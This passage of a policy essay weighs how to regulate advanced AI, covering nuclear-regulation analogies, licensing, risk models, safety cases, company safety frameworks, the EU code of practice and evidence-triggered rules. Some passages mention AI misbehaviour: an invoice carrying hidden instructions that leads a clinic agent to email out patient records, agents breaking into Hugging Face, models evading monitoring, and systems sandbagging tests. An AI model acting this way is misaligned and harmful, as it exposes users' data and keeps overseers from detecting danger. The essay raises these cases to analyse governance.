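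In Gan's model, safety research lowers the monthly hazard, and this policy cuts the sum of the monthly hazards by a factor of about 17. The same cut would shrink a 1 percent risk to about 0.06 percent, a reduction worth about $94,000 to each American. For the delay to cost that much in lost services, AI services would have to be worth more than $720,000 a person over five years, well above the country's entire current output. This comparison leaves out people who would die waiting for cures, but it shows that a well-designed delay could cost far less than the reduction in risk is worth.

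### Did strict nuclear rules cost lives?

Opponents of strict AI rules often point to nuclear power. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that reactors would supply half of the country's electricity by the end of the century. They supplied about a fifth, and utilities completed fewer than half of the reactors on order in 1974. Coal supplied about half, and its pollution killed tens of thousands of Americans a year around 2000. Replacing half of the coal plants with reactors would probably have saved over 10,000 lives a year.

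The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, reports that a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that the cost of building American reactors rose from $650 to around $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. It is harder to determine how much of this increase came from regulation.

Devanney, in *Nuclear is Too Costly*, blames the high cost of nuclear power on the American rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", which resembles ALARP. He says regulators could demand improvements for as long as a plant could afford them, so nuclear power became at least as expensive as its competitors. Coal prices later fell, but the safety requirements stayed. He points out that orders for new reactors largely stopped in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island and while nuclear power was still popular. As written, however, the rule requires operators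 to weigh the cost of improvements against the benefit to public health. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, which gave utilities another reason to stop ordering reactors.

American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* puts the burden of regulation at $60 million a year per plant, and reports that operating costs rose almost exactly in step with the number of Nuclear Regulatory Commission restrictions. That correlation is weak evidence that the restrictions raised costs, because two quantities that both rise over time will usually track each other closely even if neither affects the other.

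*Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on the New Nuclear in the US*, a 2022 study from the University of North Carolina, treats regulation as one significant cause of the decline in new reactors, alongside the lack of standard designs, uneven local support, builders' loss of experience and the absence of a national plan. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* responds that standard designs have mainly succeeded in countries such as France, South Korea and China, where central authorities run both the electricity system and the nuclear industry. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, though sympathetic to nuclear power, concedes that cheap natural gas is a major obstacle to new reactors. Strict rules probably raised costs and prolonged the use of coal, but we can't tell from this evidence by how much.

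The evidence from Japan is more direct, though it concerns a shutdown. After the Fukushima accident, Japan closed its reactors and electricity became more expensive, so people heated their homes less. According to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Costs*, the reduced heating caused 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, about ten times the 130 deaths expected from the accident's radiation.

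The lesson applies to AI only in part. Reactor accidents kill a limited number of people, so a rule that prevents them can easily cause more deaths than it avoids. If AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, strict rules that removed the risk would have to cause about 80 million deaths before they did more harm than good. If the true chance is one in a million, the figure is only 8,000, and excessive caution becomes a serious danger.

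### People who have not agreed to the risk

Bostrom's comparison with surgery omits the patient's consent, as the mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!*. Häggström wants "a solid majority of the world's population" to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He suspects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing what people would choose.

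People would have good reasons to disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, and someone with 60 years left no more than 25 percent. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk than rich people. A majority vote could therefore force the old and sick to wait for treatments they need, or force the young to take a risk they would refuse. A vote would still give both groups more say than they have when a few companies and governments decide.

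Restrictions also affect people who never agreed to them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments should explain such policies, especially when the policies burden some people much more than others. Letting development continue also divides risks and benefits unevenly, because everyone bears the risk and investors in AI companies receive a large share of the profits.

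Future generations would lose the most from extinction, and nobody can ask them whether they accept the risk. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a thousand years, a 1 percent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 1.3 billion future lives, sixteen times the expected deaths among people alive today. A delay of a few years would hardly change that total, so anyone who gives future people equal weight should be willing to wait much longer for a safer system. Bostrom made this argument in 2003. In the 2026 paper he deliberately considers only people who already exist and leaves the wider question for later work. Häggström replies that Bostrom must take responsibility for that choice, because misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the later work is done.

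Jones finds that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no longer lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent when γ is 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. But that result again assumes that people must build AI now or never. If they could build the same AI safely fifty years later, nearly all of those generations would still get the longer lives.

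Advanced AI might also protect future generations from other dangers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching AI against the dangers humanity faces while it waits, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. That depends on how large those dangers are. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons comes to about 1 in 100,000 a year. If that were the only other danger, a ten-year delay would add 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI from 1 percent to 0.98 percent. Engineered pandemics could make waiting considerably more dangerous.

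*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against giving extinction any special weight and for judging AI by the same trade-offs as housing or medical policy. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think the interests of future people matter, but that a democratic government can't base its policy on them alone, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by everyone alive today. They calculate that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even with no weight on future generations.

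## Would licensing AI as reactors and aircraft are licensed still be ordinary regulation?

A government that wanted to do more to prevent an AI catastrophe could use licensing, a kind of rule that already exists. In the United States, a company needs the government's permission to build a reactor, sell a new drug or put a new airliner into service, and it must first show that the product is safe enough. Since these are all normal technologies, someone can agree that governments should treat AI like other technologies and still want AI companies to need a licence.

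Ordinary regulation includes instruments of very different strictness.

| Instrument | What a company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | Household goods |
| Standards | Meet technical requirements, often by checking its own products | American cars |
| Incident reporting | Tell a regulator when something goes wrong | Medical devices |
| Approval before sale | Convince a regulator that the product is safe | New drugs |
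| Licence to build and operate | Get permission for the activity and keep to its conditions | Nuclear power stations |

Governments can also regulate the same product in different ways. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, whereas in the European Union they need official approval before they can sell it. People consider cars a normal technology in both places.

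In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare AI to nuclear power, one of the most tightly licensed industries in the world. They argue that nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, is the right analogy for accidents with civilian AI. Their point is about competition between countries. An accident at a power station mostly hurts the country that runs it, so countries did not race to build reactors as they raced to build bombs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a public backlash badly limited nuclear power, so they are hardly recommending its rules.

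By their 2026 definition, a licensing regime for AI models would still be fairly extraordinary, mainly because it would restrict careful companies to prevent harms that nobody has demonstrated. Drug approval also burdens careful manufacturers, but Congress introduced it by ordinary legislation after a demonstrated harm. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for toxicity, killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

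Reactors are a harder case for this definition. Congress introduced licences for private reactors in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened and before any reactor accident had harmed the American public. However, the 1954 law replaced a government monopoly, so its licences allowed companies to do something previously forbidden, whereas licensing AI models would restrict something companies can already do.

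A better objection to licensing is that it usually applies to products with a particular purpose. Nobody needs a licence to design an electric motor or a computer, even though both are used in dangerous machines. Supporters of licensing can answer that they want to license only the most capable AI models, which, unlike electric motors, can break into another company's servers. The two sides then disagree about how dangerous those models are, and calling AI "normal" does not settle that question.

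### What approval would require

Touzet and colleagues describe one way to approve AI systems under a risk tolerance, a limit the regulator states in advance. The developer builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a hazard to harm and estimates how likely and severe each one is. Independent experts check the model, and the regulator compares its estimates with the limit before deciding whether the developer may release the system. The risk model also supplies evidence for a safety case, the developer's documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

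Suppose one model is allowed at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of helping someone kill 1,000 or more people, the figure on the extended British line for industrial sites. Touzet and colleagues cite a simple formula for this kind of risk, which multiplies the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. The inputs here are invented.

1. Tests leave a 50 percent chance that the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.
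2. If it could, there would be a 2 percent chance each year that somebody would try.
3. An attempt would have a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 or more people.
4. The yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit.
5. The developer adds a filter that it expects to stop nine attempts in ten. This brings the risk down to exactly 1 in 100,000.
6. Independent reviewers get past the filter half the time. The risk is then 5 in 100,000, and the regulator refuses approval.
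7. The developer offers the model only to vetted laboratories, which makes an attempt ten times less likely. The risk falls to 5 in a million, half the limit.

The calculation covers only one route to disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk because they leave out so many scenarios. A regulator could use a lower bound to refuse a licence but not to grant one, since the missing scenarios might take the total over the limit.

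The steps may also depend on one another. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Analysts who treat those abilities as independent can greatly underestimate the chance of a successful attack. Analysts also cannot check the final number against experience, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, a laboratory trial with novices can test the first step of the calculation above.

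A safety case has to persuade a reviewer that the system cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. High confidence is hard to reach because the argument usually depends on many claims. If it needs ten independent claims and each is 99 percent certain, the chance that all ten are true is about 90 percent. If any false claim could lead to the catastrophe, meeting a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 would require each claim to have at most about a one in a million chance of being false. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and warn that using them when the hazards are poorly understood could create a false sense of safety.

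Independent review is the least controversial part of licensing. In a survey of experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would effectively reduce the risk. Almost all of them thought such audits were technically feasible. The experts at the 2026 workshop said that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

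Some authorities refuse to certify anything on the basis of a calculated probability. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to ensure that its submarines stay watertight and can recover from flooding. It accepts only verifiable evidence, such as a test of the hull under pressure. Touzet and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for the most severe AI risks, but they explain that current AI systems can't provide them because developers can't list every accident a general-purpose system might cause, the system may find ways around its rules, and nobody can directly test for a catastrophic loss of control. A regulator that applied the submarine standard today would have to refuse every advanced model, so the licensing requirement would amount to a halt.

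Reactor licensing is more forgiving in one respect, because operators must follow detailed engineering rules rather than meet a calculated limit on risk. Regulators could copy that approach for AI only if they knew which engineering rules would make a model safe. Until then, they would have to rely more on uncertain risk estimates than nuclear regulators do.

### What AI companies and the EU code offer instead

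After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

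None of the twelve companies stated a risk tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such a harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99 percent of attempts to get around them. In the worked example, a reviewer would therefore have had no limit to compare the risk with and no target to test the filter against.

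Promises to stop were also weak. OpenAI committed to halting development if a model reached its highest risk level without adequate safeguards, but xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Most of the companies showed no evidence of having a senior executive responsible for risk.

These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The standard was deliberately demanding for such a young industry. SaferAI carried out the assessment and had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the assessment. But anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability, so that finding depends much less on the scorers' judgment than the percentages do.

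AI companies use capability thresholds instead of stating a limit on risk. When a model can do a certain dangerous thing, stricter precautions apply. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. The equivalent for aircraft would be limiting engine power instead of the crash rate. But developers can test for a capability now, while nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. Capability thresholds would be more useful if developers explained how each one keeps the risk below a stated limit.

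Some companies also measure risk against what their competitors do. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had released similar capabilities without such safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total danger. If ten companies reason this way one after another, their small additions can add up to a large increase in danger.

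In the European Union, companies have to justify such choices. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a company that follows it is presumed to be obeying the law.

A company that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable and include a safety margin in case tests are inadequate, safeguards fail or the model later improves. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and reassess the risk. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office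 a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The report to the AI Office is similar to a safety case, but the regulator sets no numerical limit. Each company decides what risk is acceptable and may express its estimate in words such as "moderate". The company also doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that it is progress to make companies choose unacceptable levels of capability in advance, rather than just before a launch. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA decides how rare a catastrophic failure must be, and the manufacturer must meet that standard.

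### Approving uses instead of models

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have regulators approve particular uses of AI than license models. They argue that harm depends on context, which a developer can't foresee for every customer, and that licensing models would concentrate power in a few companies. They also want regulators to distinguish between uses within a sector. An insurance company might use AI to decide claims, which can ruin a customer, or to turn scanned forms into text. Labelling all AI in insurance "high-risk" would burden the harmless use along with the dangerous one.

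The fear of concentration is reasonable, but licensing does not always concentrate an industry. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, while many companies develop new drugs, which also need approval. The enormous cost of designing an airliner would keep the number of manufacturers small even without certification, and the cost of training the most capable AI models has a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. They assumed that its strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the AI Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. A licensing requirement intended for a few giant companies could likewise spread to many smaller ones unless the government kept updating the threshold.

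Drug regulators already combine the two kinds of approval. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for stated uses, and doctors may prescribe it for others. This works because most drugs have only a few plausible uses. A general-purpose AI model has so many that nearly all would fall outside any list a regulator approved.

An agent that works across several sectors is a good test of approval by use. A clinic might use one agent to summarise patients' records, pay suppliers and answer email. A medical regulator could reasonably approve the summaries, and a financial regulator could approve the payments. But if a criminal sent the clinic an invoice containing hidden instructions, the agent might obey them and email out the patients' records. Each job would be safe enough by itself, but the danger comes from giving one agent access to both private records and messages from strangers.

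Narayanan and Kapoor support the security principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access it needs for each task. The principle answers this example well, because the clinic could use separate agents and keep patient records from the one that reads invoices. A regulator could require this separation without licensing the underlying model, but it would still need authority over the whole arrangement, which neither the medical nor the financial regulator in the example has.

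The argument that an AI lacks the context to recognize misuse is weaker for agents than for a chatbot that writes a single email. An agent that plans a whole fraud, from choosing the victims to moving the money, has much more evidence of what it is doing, and so does the company running it. Criminals could divide the work among several agents to hide its purpose, but that would make the fraud harder to carry out.

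Approval by use also doesn't cover a developer's own computers, where OpenAI's agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make that decision. Regulators in other industries do oversee research. The NRC, for instance, licenses research reactors as well as power stations, because an experiment can release radiation even at a reactor that sells no electricity.

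Regulators can oversee both models and their uses. The FAA separately certifies the design of an aircraft, the airline that operates it and the pilots who fly it. For AI, one regulator could review the most capable models for dangers present in every use, such as a tendency to evade monitoring, while sector regulators handle other risks. This would concentrate less power than a licence covering every risk, but it would still let officials stop a release, which is the authority that Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid.

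### Rules that tighten with the evidence

A government could also start with mild rules and commit to stricter ones if certain evidence appears. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that agreed risk levels give regulators definite points at which to require stronger precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to be ready to change course if AI does not develop as they expect. The triggers in this table are illustrative.

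| Evidence | Rule that takes effect |
|---|---|
| None needed | Liability, incident reporting and published safety plans |
| A controlled trial shows that a model helps novices with the practical steps of making a dangerous virus | An independent audit before release |
| A developer's agents break into outside computers | A licence to train and test agents of similar ability |
| The developer cannot make a convincing safety case for more capable agents | A pause until it can |

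If a government had adopted this list in early 2025, the trial with novices would not have triggered an audit, because it found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference. The July 2026 break-in would have triggered the licence. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that known precautions would have prevented the break-in, and that OpenAI's carelessness does not justify requiring other developers to have a licence. One advantage of a conditional rule is that people have to argue about such objections before anyone knows which company will be affected.

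Conditional rules also partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policies based on forecasts, because the restriction applies only after a specified event has happened. The rules still involve some forecasting, since choosing a trigger requires a view about which events are signs of worse to come.

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Developers know the most about their models, but they have an interest in the answer. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking skills.

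A government agency would be more independent if it had enough experts. The leaders of the EU drafting group recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and hiring much faster, at higher pay. Another possibility is an international scientific panel, and the 2026 workshop discussed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. Participants liked how it combines many independent studies but noted that needing consensus exposes it to political pressure. A law passed in advance could set what happens once the trigger is met, leaving an independent panel to decide only whether the evidence meets it.

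A law that fixes what happens when a trigger is met stops officials from ignoring inconvenient evidence, but it also makes a badly chosen trigger more harmful. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Rats that ate large amounts of saccharin later developed bladder tumours, and in 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener. Congress suspended the ban within months. Scientists eventually concluded that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people.

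The rule could also act too late. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, evaluators test for it every six months, and an agency needs a year to set up a licensing system. Up to 18 months could pass between a model crossing the trigger and the licence taking effect. The ability could grow about 23-fold in that time, so the trigger would have to be set below a twentieth of the dangerous level. If the government passed the law and hired the staff beforehand, so that licensing could begin within a month, the ability could grow only about 3.4-fold.

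More frequent testing would shorten the delay further. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought analysts should update their risk models whenever important evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI model, and not only on a fixed schedule. Companies that sign the EU code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A regulator could use these estimates to prepare, but companies would know that an early date might bring stricter rules sooner.

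Conditional rules don't help if a catastrophe comes without warning. They suit biological misuse fairly well, because researchers can measure how much a model helps novices before anyone attempts an attack. They are less suited to loss of control, because a dangerously capable system might deliberately do badly in tests, hiding the evidence that would trigger the rule. A government that worries mainly about loss of control has more reason to demand a safety case from the start.
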